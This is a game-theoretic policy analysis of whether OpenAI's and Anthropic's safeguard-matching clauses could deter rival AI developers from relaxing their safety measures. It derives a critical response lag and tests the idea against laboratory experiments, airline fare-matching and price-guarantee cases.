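# Response lags and durable leads as limits on safeguard-matching deterrence between AI developers

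## What is a safeguard-matching clause, and how could it deter a rival?

A safeguard-matching clause is a term in an AI developer's safety policy that makes its own safeguards, or its readiness to pause, depend on what rival developers do. These policies are voluntary and mostly concern the company's own models. In them, the company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Safeguards include filters that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, monitoring of users' and models' activity, and security around a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run.

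Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while its rivals do not may fall behind. Each company therefore has a reason to weaken its own. A matching clause might remove that reason. If developer B expects developer A to drop its safeguards as soon as B does, B cannot expect to pull ahead by dropping them. Their relative position would stay the same, and the race would become more dangerous. This is deterrence in the ordinary sense, in which B refrains because it expects A's response to take away the benefit. Much of the argument's appeal is that it requires no treaty or regulator. However, A must respond in time, and its response must undo whatever B gained in the meantime.

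OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a safeguard-matching clause. The clauses differ considerably, and neither reads like a threat.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. In this report,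 a developer "restrains" if it keeps such requirements and accepts the pace they allow, and "relaxes" if it weakens them to move faster.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk", covers the possibility that another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Risk in the world would then rise whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards would provide less protection. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that capability area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*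 (2025), uses "may adjust" and lists four conditions, which are confirmation, acknowledgement, the risk judgement and the higher level of protection. It mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, so a model that a rival uses only internally is covered by the framework's wording but not by the announcement's.

By using "could" and "may", OpenAI reserves a right to relax its safeguards but doesn't tell rivals that it will. Section 4.3 also shows rivals how far OpenAI could go in response, and that limit weakens deterrence. Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10, both companies were at 8, and the rival dropped to 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, say, but not to 3, and the condition on overall risk might stop it well above 4. The rival would keep whatever speed it gained from the remaining difference. OpenAI says it set this floor to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. That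 seems sensible, but a company trying to deter a rival would want the rival to expect a full match.

Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends whether to deploy, considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not repeat the conditions of section 4.3 there, including public acknowledgement. Some matching could therefore happen within ordinary deployment decisions, where outsiders would not notice it and rivals would not be deterred by it.

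A rival will also struggle to tell when OpenAI has lowered a safeguard requirement if OpenAI has not fixed how high the requirement was to begin with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment from April 2025, found the new version clearer than the old one but criticized its sections on safeguards for mostly leaving out the level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism was not about section 4.3, but it is relevant to the baseline for judging any change made under that section.

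In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It contains no clause on rivals' safeguards. It does not replace the earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still using the earlier framework to judge a new model in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased.

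### Anthropic's conditional restraint

Anthropic started with a stricter policy before adopting its clause. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 (2026), effective 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

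The introduction to version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties each acting sensibly produce a result none of them wants. By Anthropic's account, its previous policy aimed for an acceptable absolute level of risk from its own models whether or not other developers did the same. But the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the measures it expects to carry out regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the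 whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Appendix A ties those recommendations to rivals' conduct through three scenarios. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clause.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer undertakes | Effect if a rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Nothing; it may lower its own requirements, under conditions | OpenAI gains a permission to relax part of the way |
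| Anthropic, "Anthropic in the lead" | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | None directly; the commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, "Competitors have strong safety measures" | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can | The commitment to delay no longer applies |
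| Anthropic, "General upleveling" | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to meet or exceed it, without necessarily delaying | None |

The table does not cover the case that matters most for deterrence. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about level, and one of the rivals has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. A single frontier rival with weak safeguards is therefore enough to end the obligation, even if the other rival is careful.

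The lapse of a commitment does not guarantee that Anthropic will relax its precautions. Anthropic (2026) clarified with version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it says in the appendix that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where no scenario applies. Also, if the argument that rivals already impose much of the risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report behind that decision. This is good for safety, but it gives a rival another reason to doubt that Anthropic will match it.

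Anthropic's commitments to delay also apply only above a high threshold. The model must be "highly capable", which refers to automated AI research. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps the three scenarios but narrows what counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic would not treat it as crossed if AI tools were speeding research up dramatically but other factors kept overall progress constant or slowed it. In that version, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that the company will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

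All of this concerns safeguards more than speed. A company can keep every safeguard in place and still do its research as fast as it can, and the appendix addresses pace only in terms of delay. Anthropic seems to have noticed this gap. Its roadmap of 19 October 2026 treats research speed as a separate policy question, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

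### Why deterrence is the reader's inference

A deterrent threat, in the usual sense, has a trigger that its target can recognise, a stated response, and a speaker who wants the target to hold back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has issued one. OpenAI presents its clause as an adjustment to a world that someone else has made riskier. Anthropic's purpose is closer to reassurance. It hopes that commitments of this sort may help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, provided that other developers invest in visibly demonstrating their own care. In effect, Anthropic is offering to be careful if it can see that others are, rather than threatening to make careless rivals regret it.

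A rival may still be deterred, even if neither company intends it. It can reason that loosening its safeguards would release Anthropic from a commitment to delay and allow OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards, and that it would then face faster competitors. But both companies say they would rather not use that freedom, so the rival would have to guess whether they would, and how soon.

Their public statements in the autumn of 2026 do little to make the guess more certain. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Such a pause would make restraint conditional and invite rivals to join. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an essay OpenAI published on 30 November called for shared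 standards so that cautious laboratories would not suffer a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This weakens the deterrence argument, because a company cannot match safeguards it does not know about, and a rival aware of this has less to fear.

Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's restraint as an example to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called its steps "voluntary and unilateral". They included a pause in the general release of new frontier models and a six-week delay to the early training of the next one, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes as a proactive measure rather than a reaction to a security or safety risk. In these reports, Anthropic did not make either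 step conditional on a rival doing the same.

### The game without matching

The case for a deterrent effect therefore has to rest on incentives, which a small game can illustrate. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or relax. The first number in each cell is A's annual payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A relaxes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

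A developer that relaxes alone gets a payoff of T = 4 because it moves faster than its rival and takes customers, investment and research talent. When both restrain, each gets R = 3. When both relax, each gets P = 1 because neither gets ahead and both run a greater risk of disaster. A developer that restrains alone gets S = 0 because it pays for safeguards and falls behind. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument in this simple form depends only on their order, T > R > P > S.

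If B restrains, A gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by restraining. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by relaxing and 0 by restraining. A does better by relaxing in both cases, so it does not need to predict what B will do. Game theorists say that relaxing "dominates" restraining. B reasons the same way, so both relax and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from joint restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it has the same structure as Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting its policy.

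AI developers may not face these payoffs. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at what it called a real competitive cost, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". In the matrix above, a developer that restrains without any assurance about its rival is making a mistake, so either both companies erred or restraint brings them something the matrix omits. Amodei argues that restraint has such benefits. He reports that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy the practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Relaxing beats restraining by 1 in each column (4 against 3, and 1 against 0), so if a good reputation or avoiding its own accidents were worth more than 1 a year to a developer, restraint would dominate and there would be nothing to deter. Amodei does not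 claim that the benefits are that large. He also calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real", and Anthropic's policy addresses that possibility. The prisoner's dilemma is a fair working assumption, though probably too pessimistic for some companies at some times.

### The game with instantaneous matching

Now suppose A adopts a matching policy and can carry it out with no delay. A restrains for as long as B does and relaxes the moment B relaxes, so B can no longer reach the cell in which it relaxes alone and earns 4. B can restrain and earn 3 or relax and earn 1, so it restrains. A's policy has removed the outcome that made relaxing attractive, without changing B's character or its view of AI risk.

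If both developers can adopt the policy, each chooses between a policy of matching the other's safeguards and one of relaxing its own regardless of what the other does.

| | B matches | B relaxes regardless |
|---|---|---|
| A matches | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A relaxes regardless | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Joint restraint is now stable, because a developer that abandons matching while the other keeps to it falls from 3 to 1. But joint relaxation is still possible. If A expects B to relax regardless and there is no delay, A gets 1 whichever policy it picks. It then has no positive reason to match, though it might as well do so in the hope that B does too. Any delay, however short, makes matching slightly worse than relaxing against a rival determined to relax, because during the delay the matching developer gets 0 while the rival gets 4.

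With a short delay, then, each developer does best by matching the other, whether the other restrains itself or relaxes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The outcome depends on what each party expects of the other. Anthropic's scenario about competitors with strong safeguards has this structure. If two developers each held only that commitment, promising to be careful on strong evidence that the other was, they could honour it by both restraining themselves or by both relaxing.

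Once both developers have relaxed their safeguards, restoring them is harder than keeping them would have been. The first developer to restore its safeguards sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0 until its rival follows. OpenAI's section 4.3 contains no promise to raise requirements again once a rival does, and Anthropic's commitment takes effect again only with strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

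A third developer complicates deterrence further because A cannot direct its response at B alone. In the two-player game, when A relaxes its safeguards, the only rival affected is the one that provoked it. If C is also at the frontier, A moves faster against C as well, even though C has kept its safeguards, and C then has its own reason to respond. One defection can therefore lead all three to relax their safeguards. That prospect might make each developer more cautious about relaxing first, or it might make all of them doubt that anyone would match a defection.

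Even in the two-player game, deterrence depends on two assumptions built into the instantaneous case. The first is that the match is fast. A real developer has to detect a rival's relaxation, decide what to do and carry it out, and during that response lag the rival earns 4 a year instead of 3. The critical lag is the longest lag at which relaxing first still does not pay. The second assumption is that the match removes the first mover's advantage. In the matrix, the payoffs become 1 each as soon as A responds, so the first mover keeps no benefit from its months ahead. But a first mover that used those months to train a better model, sign up customers or speed up its research might go on earning more than 1 long after the other developer had dropped every safeguard it was prepared to drop.

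## How fast must matching be to remove the gain?

Suppose A has a matching clause, both developers currently restrain, and B is considering relaxing. If B relaxes, it earns T a year until A's response takes effect L years later, and P a year from then on. If it doesn't, it keeps earning R a year. B therefore weighs a few better years against a long run of worse ones, so A's response must take effect by a certain deadline to remove the gain from relaxing.

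### The critical lag

B cares less about later payoffs than about earlier ones. At an effective discount rate of ρ per year, a payoff t years away counts for e^(−ρt) of its full value. With ρ = 0.5, a payoff one year away counts for 61%, and a payoff five years away for 8%.

Until A responds, relaxing brings B an extra T − R a year. After A responds, it costs B R − P a year compared with continued restraint. Discounting and adding up each stream gives:

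Gain from relaxing = (T − R)(1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ

Loss from relaxing = (R − P)e^(−ρL)/ρ

Relaxing does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss. Multiplying both sides by ρ and collecting the terms in e^(−ρL) turns that condition into (T − P)e^(−ρL) ≥ T − R. Taking logarithms then gives the longest lag that A can afford:

L ≤ L* = (1/ρ) ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]

T − P is how much B's payoff falls when A matches and B goes from relaxing alone to relaxing alongside A. T − R is how much B gains by relaxing alone instead of restraining. The larger the fall is relative to the gain, the longer A can take to match. The logarithm comes from compound discounting, and 1/ρ converts the result into years. S, A's payoff while it restrains alone, does not appear because A's losses during the lag affect whether A wants a matching policy, but not B's decision.

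With the payoffs used earlier, T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, so the drop (T − P) is 3 and the temptation (T − R) is 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and dividing by ρ = 0.5 gives L* = 2.2 years. If A responds after one year, B gains 0.79 in present value and loses 2.43, so restraint is better for B. If A takes three years, B gains 1.55 and loses 0.89.

These numbers are illustrative, and 2.2 years is not an estimate of how long a real developer has. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which gives some idea of how much compute a company might save by going without it. Converting that saving into a yearly payoff would require further assumptions about customers and research progress.

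### What shortens the deadline

The table keeps R = 3 and P = 1 and varies the other two quantities. Each entry is the critical lag in years.

| | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| T = 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| T = 10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A larger T shortens the deadline, even though it also gives B more to lose when A responds. Raising T from 4 to 10 increases the drop from 3 to 9, but it increases the temptation from 1 to 7. A worse outcome from joint relaxation lengthens the deadline. With T = 4 and ρ = 0.5, lowering P from 1 to 0 raises the critical lag from 2.2 years to 2.8. Developers who believe an unrestrained race would be very dangerous are therefore somewhat easier to deter, at least if they expect the danger to come mainly when everyone relaxes.

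Doubling ρ halves the deadline, and ρ can be high even for a patient developer. Suppose B discounts the future at 0.1 a year, which on its own would give A 11 years to respond. If B also thinks the race could end at any time, at a rate of 0.4 a year (roughly a one-in-three chance in any given year), the two rates add up to ρ = 0.5, and A's deadline falls to 2.2 years. The deadline is shorter because B gets the gain from relaxing early, and the race may end before the punishment comes.

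The equivalence is standard. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) uses it for a game played in rounds. If players weight next round's payoff by δ and the game ends each round with probability ε, they behave as they would in an endless game with a weight of δ(1 − ε). *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise adds the risk of disaster to the discount rate.

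This treatment applies only if payoffs stop for both developers when the race ends, and B's relaxation does not change when it ends or who benefits. A race that ends with a prize for the leader does not meet these conditions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace in each round, until one of them develops AI that can substitute for human cognition on most tasks. With probability p, neither succeeds in a given round. The benefits of joint restraint before the race ends therefore have a weight of p/(1 − p), the expected number of further rounds. This is nine rounds at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.5. When p is close to 1, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint as long as joint restraint gives higher payoffs before the race ends than joint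 acceleration does. When p is lower, the size of the final prize matters too.

### When the response is incomplete

So far, A's response has brought B all the way down to P. If it leaves B with a higher payoff, Q, the drop is smaller and A has to act sooner:

L* = (1/ρ) ln[(T − Q)/(T − R)]

With the original numbers, the critical lag is 1.4 years at Q = 2. At Q = 3 it is zero, because B earns as much after the response as it did under joint restraint and keeps what it gained before the response. If Q is above 3, B gains by relaxing its safeguards even when A responds instantly.

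OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than its rival means it would match only part of a cut in the rival's safeguards. In the earlier example, both companies start with safeguards at 8 out of 10 and the rival drops to 3. We can assume, for simplicity, that the rival's payoff falls from 4 towards 1 in proportion to the share of the cut that OpenAI matches.

| OpenAI lowers its safeguards to | Share of the rival's cut matched | Rival's payoff afterwards (Q) | Critical lag |
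|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ruled out by section 4.3) | 100% | 1.0 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 60% | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| 6 | 40% | 2.8 | 0.4 years |
| 7 | 20% | 3.4 | None; relaxing always pays |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's speed matters only if OpenAI matches more than a third of the rival's cut. The promise to stay more protective weakens deterrence fairly little by itself, since stopping one point above the rival shortens the deadline by only about five months. The condition on overall risk could weaken deterrence much more, and if it held OpenAI at 7, the clause would not deter at all.

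The proportional assumption could be wrong in either direction. More protective safeguards are not necessarily slower, and if OpenAI could get the same protection with less delay, its rival would keep less of an advantage than the table suggests. But some safeguards are all or nothing. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A rival that kept developing during the halt would retain nearly all of its advantage until OpenAI resumed, and section 4.3 doesn't specify whether an adjustment could lift the halt. The wording dates from April 2025 and may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

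A response can also be incomplete because it doesn't last. Suppose that both developers return to restraint N years after A's match. B's punishment is then shorter, and the critical lag becomes:

L* = (1/ρ) ln[1 + (R − P)(1 − e^(−ρN))/(T − R)]

A has 1.6 years to respond if the punishment lasts two years, and 1.2 years if it lasts one. A promise to restore safeguards soon would limit the danger once deterrence had failed, but it would also make failure more likely.

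### Which game the lag produces

If both developers have matching clauses, the response lag determines which game they are playing. The table assumes full matching and the original numbers, and shows each outcome as the constant yearly payoff with the same present value.

| Response lag | Both match | B relaxes against a matching A: B's payoff | B relaxes against a matching A: A's payoff | Both relax |
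|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2.2 years (L*) | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 years | 3 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A never responds | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With a lag of one year, if A matches, B gets 3 by matching and 2.2 by relaxing. If A relaxes regardless, B gets 0.6 by matching and 1 by relaxing. B's best reply is therefore to do what A does, which makes the game a stag hunt. With a lag of three years, B does better by relaxing whether A matches (3.3 against 3) or relaxes (1 against 0.2), so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma even with matching clauses. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when the lag exceeds L*.

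Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line in the one-shot version of their model, but there the stakes determine which game the developers play. It is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected benefit of a better chance at arriving first exceeds the shared harm from riskier AI, and a coordination game (of which the stag hunt is one kind) if the harm is larger. With matching clauses, a faster response can change the game even if the stakes stay the same.

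A lag just under L* helps little, because in a stag hunt each developer has to judge how likely the other is to match. With these payoffs, matching is the better choice only if that probability is at least (e^(ρL) − 1)/2. For a three-month lag this is 7%, so B could be very doubtful about A and still do best by matching. For a one-year lag it is 32%, and for a two-year lag it is 86%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to match anyone, so 86% seems a lot of confidence to expect. The practical deadline is therefore probably well short of 2.2 years, even on numbers that put L* at 2.2 years.

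### The same condition in repeated-game theory

Game theorists usually study this problem as a repeated game, in which the players face the same choice round after round. The central result is the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough and there is no known last round, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. In equilibrium, no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Continued joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma is one outcome that players can sustain this way.

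The usual way to support restraint is a "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player restrains until the other relaxes and then relaxes forever. If δ is the weight a player gives to next round's payoff, grim trigger deters relaxation when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or one third with the payoffs used here. But Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, note that patient players can just as easily settle into relaxing in every round. They also credit the mathematician John Nash with observing that a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. Both players will relax in the last round whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to restrain in the round before that, and so on back to the start.

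In the basic version of the theorem, each player sees what the others did before choosing again. Fudenberg and colleagues drop that assumption. In their simplest case, every player learns of a move at most K rounds after it happens. They divide the rounds into K + 1 separate "threads". With a delay of up to two rounds, for instance, rounds 1, 4 and 7 belong to one thread, rounds 2, 5 and 8 to another, and rounds 3, 6 and 9 to the third. Players respond only to earlier moves in the same thread, all of which they have seen by the thread's next round. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without delay, except that its rounds are further apart. The weight players put on the next round falls from δ to δ^(K+1), as if they were less patient.

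Applying the grim-trigger condition to a single thread recovers the critical lag. With monthly rounds and ρ = 0.5 a year, δ is about 0.96. δ^26 is just above one third and δ^27 is below it, so the critical lag is 26 months, or about 2.2 years.

Delay matters less when at least one player quickly notices a deviation. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma that also has payoffs of 4, 3 and 1. When everyone sees every move immediately, the players need a δ of at least one third. If players 1 and 3 see each other's moves one round late, while player 2 still sees both immediately, players 1 and 3 need a δ of at least 0.414. Longer delays raise this threshold further, but never above one half as long as at least one other player observes each player immediately. The immediate observer starts punishing straight away, which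 cuts the deviator's payoff from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

This suggests that deterrence between AI developers could depend more on the quickest rival than on the slowest. But in Kinateder's example, one player's response alone halves the deviator's payoff. If one developer's response still left the first mover with a payoff of 3 or more, deterrence would also depend on how quickly the other rivals responded.

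Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for random delays and for observations that never arrive. For two players whose observations are accurate when they arrive, the folk theorem still holds if the chance of never finding out is small. For more than two, they prove a version in which the players also tell one another what they have seen. The chance of never finding out matters in the AI case too. If A has a probability u of never noticing B's relaxation, the ratio inside the logarithm of L* is multiplied by 1 − u. A one-in-five chance of escaping notice reduces the critical lag from 2.2 years to 1.8, and a two-in-three chance reduces it to zero. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hiding capabilities for a fixed time similarly makes restraint harder to sustain.

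These theorems offer limited reassurance because they fix the delay and then show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite it. In practice, an AI developer's patience is given, and the question is whether its rivals can respond within the time that patience allows. Kinateder states that delay can rule out some equilibria when players are less than fully patient, even though the folk theorem still holds.

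These calculations all assume that a complete match ends B's advantage. If some of B's lead survives, more patience would not solve the problem. The effect on the deadline is much like that of a weak response, because B loses less in both cases. A can correct a weak response by relaxing its safeguards further, but no change to them will take back what B has already built.

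## Do faster responses produce more restraint in experiments, markets and arms control?

The formula for the critical lag assumes a rival that calculates its payoffs correctly and is certain that a match will come. People and companies may behave differently, so the formula needs checking against cases in which response speed varied. Laboratory experiments give the cleanest evidence because an experimenter can change only the response lag.

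### Response speed in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea had undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz play a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs. Each period lasted 60 seconds, and subjects had a new random partner each time. The main sessions had 32 periods. Each player's payoff was 10 (R) if both showed restraint and 4 or 8 (P) if neither did. If only one did, that player received 0 (S) and the other received 14 or 18 (T).

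In the continuous version, subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices almost immediately. The second version divided the period into eight 7.5-second parts, and subjects saw their partner's choice only at the end of each part. In the third, a single choice counted for the whole period. The stakes and period length were the same in all three. The table gives the median share of time that both players cooperated once behaviour had settled.

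| Payoffs | Continuous | Eight parts | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 14, P = 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs hardly mattered when responses were fast. The median subject responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds, so a defector almost never gained as much as a cent. When someone stopped cooperating with more than ten seconds left, the pair resumed cooperation 85% of the time.

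In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea kept T (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) at 18 and P (the payoff when both defect) at 4, and divided the period into 2 to 60 parts. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the lag grew, and it never became established with two or four parts. With four parts, it failed even though defecting from the start against a partner who would match earned less than cooperating. The defector would earn 18 in the first quarter and 4 in each of the others, an average of 7.5, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout.

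The fixed ending probably explains some of this failure, since defecting in the last quarter was profitable and expecting that could lead subjects to defect earlier. Subjects may also have doubted that their partners would cooperate at all. Cooperation still failed even though the lag was short enough to make an opening defection unprofitable.

An AI race has no announced finishing time, so it more closely resembles experiments with random endings than those with fixed ones. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) ran both kinds with 240 subjects, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Each subject played 23 games, each against a different partner, and could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Each player earned 1 token a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. A player who defected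 alone gained 2 tokens a second while the partner lost 2.

Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average, with the same small chance of ending at every tick. The critical-lag formula likewise assumes that a race has a constant chance of ending at any moment.

| Game length | Average time a cooperator took to answer an opening defection | Median cooperation |
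|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 1.75 seconds | 84% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 1.51 seconds | 85% |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 1.40 seconds | 79% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 1.61 seconds | 47% |

With T = 2, R = 1 and P = 0, the formula gives a critical lag of 42 seconds for the longer random game and 14 seconds for the shorter one. Subjects responded much faster than either limit, yet the median cooperation rate in the shorter game was only 47%, far below the rate in the longer one.

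Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. Some of the short random games ended before a partner could respond, which made defection look like a good choice in those games, so subjects took longer to give it up. In the last five games, strategies that defected from the start still made up an estimated 15% of play in the short random treatment, compared with 1% to 7% in the other three. In a fifth treatment, games had the same mixture of lengths, but subjects knew each length in advance. Mean cooperation was 57%, between the 52% of the short random games and the 63% of the short fixed ones, so the variation in length and its unpredictability both seem to have mattered.

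If this explanation is right, it is not encouraging for AI developers. Subjects in Bologna could make a mistake against one partner and do better against the next, but developers have no practice races in which to learn that matching works.

The Bologna experiment is more reassuring, because fast responses seem to greatly weaken the argument that cooperation unravels from a known ending. All its treatments were close to continuous, and Bigoni and colleagues compare them with earlier experiments in which players chose in separate rounds. Subjects in those experiments typically learned to defect sooner as they gained experience, while subjects in Bologna learned to defect later. In the games fixed at 60 seconds, cooperation finally broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and about 7 seconds before the end in the last five.

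These experiments share the formula's main assumptions. Defecting earns a player more until the partner responds and less afterwards, and once both players have defected, neither has an advantage. A defector keeps the tokens it earned during the lag, but those tokens don't help it earn more later. The players also saw each other's choices perfectly. Bigoni and colleagues warn that imperfect monitoring could limit or eliminate cooperation when players act frequently.

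### Automatic matching by sellers

Companies have also sped up their responses to each other. Friedman and Oprea mention a computerised system that airlines began using in the early 1990s to monitor rivals' fares and adjust their own. According to the US Department of Justice, it helped them keep fares high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. Restraint in pricing means not undercutting rivals. It benefits sellers at their customers' expense, but the sellers' incentives are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

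Salop's *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (1982, published in final form in 1986) analysed how sellers can keep prices high without an enforceable agreement. In his example, two firms earn 100 each if both charge a high price and 70 each if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 140, while its rival loses 10. Undercutting is profitable unless the rival detects and answers it within the critical lag, which is 1.1 years for these payoffs when ρ = 0.5 a year.

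Salop distinguishes two remedies. Sellers can shorten the lag by exchanging information, for instance by verifying price quotations with each other, or they can change the payoffs. Suppose each firm signs a contract with an outsider that requires it to pay 50 if it cuts its price and its rival does not match the cut. Undercutting alone then earns 90 instead of 140, which is less than the 100 from keeping the price high, so neither firm wants to undercut, however slowly the other would respond.

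A price-matching guarantee combines the two remedies. A shop promises its customers any lower price that a competitor offers. If the competitor then cuts its price, the shop's customers get the same reduction without switching, so the competitor wins few of them. The response lag is close to zero, and the shop does not have to decide whether to retaliate. Salop points out two further advantages of contracts with customers. Courts will enforce them, which makes the promise credible, and customers have money at stake, which gives them a reason to watch for violations.

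The AI clauses have nothing comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised anyone that they will weaken their safeguards if a rival does, and it is hard to imagine anyone suing them for keeping safeguards too strong. Each would have to decide at the time whether to respond, knowing all the downsides of doing so.

Those costs can prevent a response even when the violation is obvious. Salop describes a seller that has promised all its customers equal treatment, so it can only cut its price for everyone. When a rival offers discounts to a few of its customers, the seller's profit falls to 80. A general price cut would reduce it to 60, so the seller tolerates the discounts. An AI developer could face the same problem if a rival relaxed one narrow safeguard and the only effective response was a broad relaxation that would anger customers, staff or regulators.

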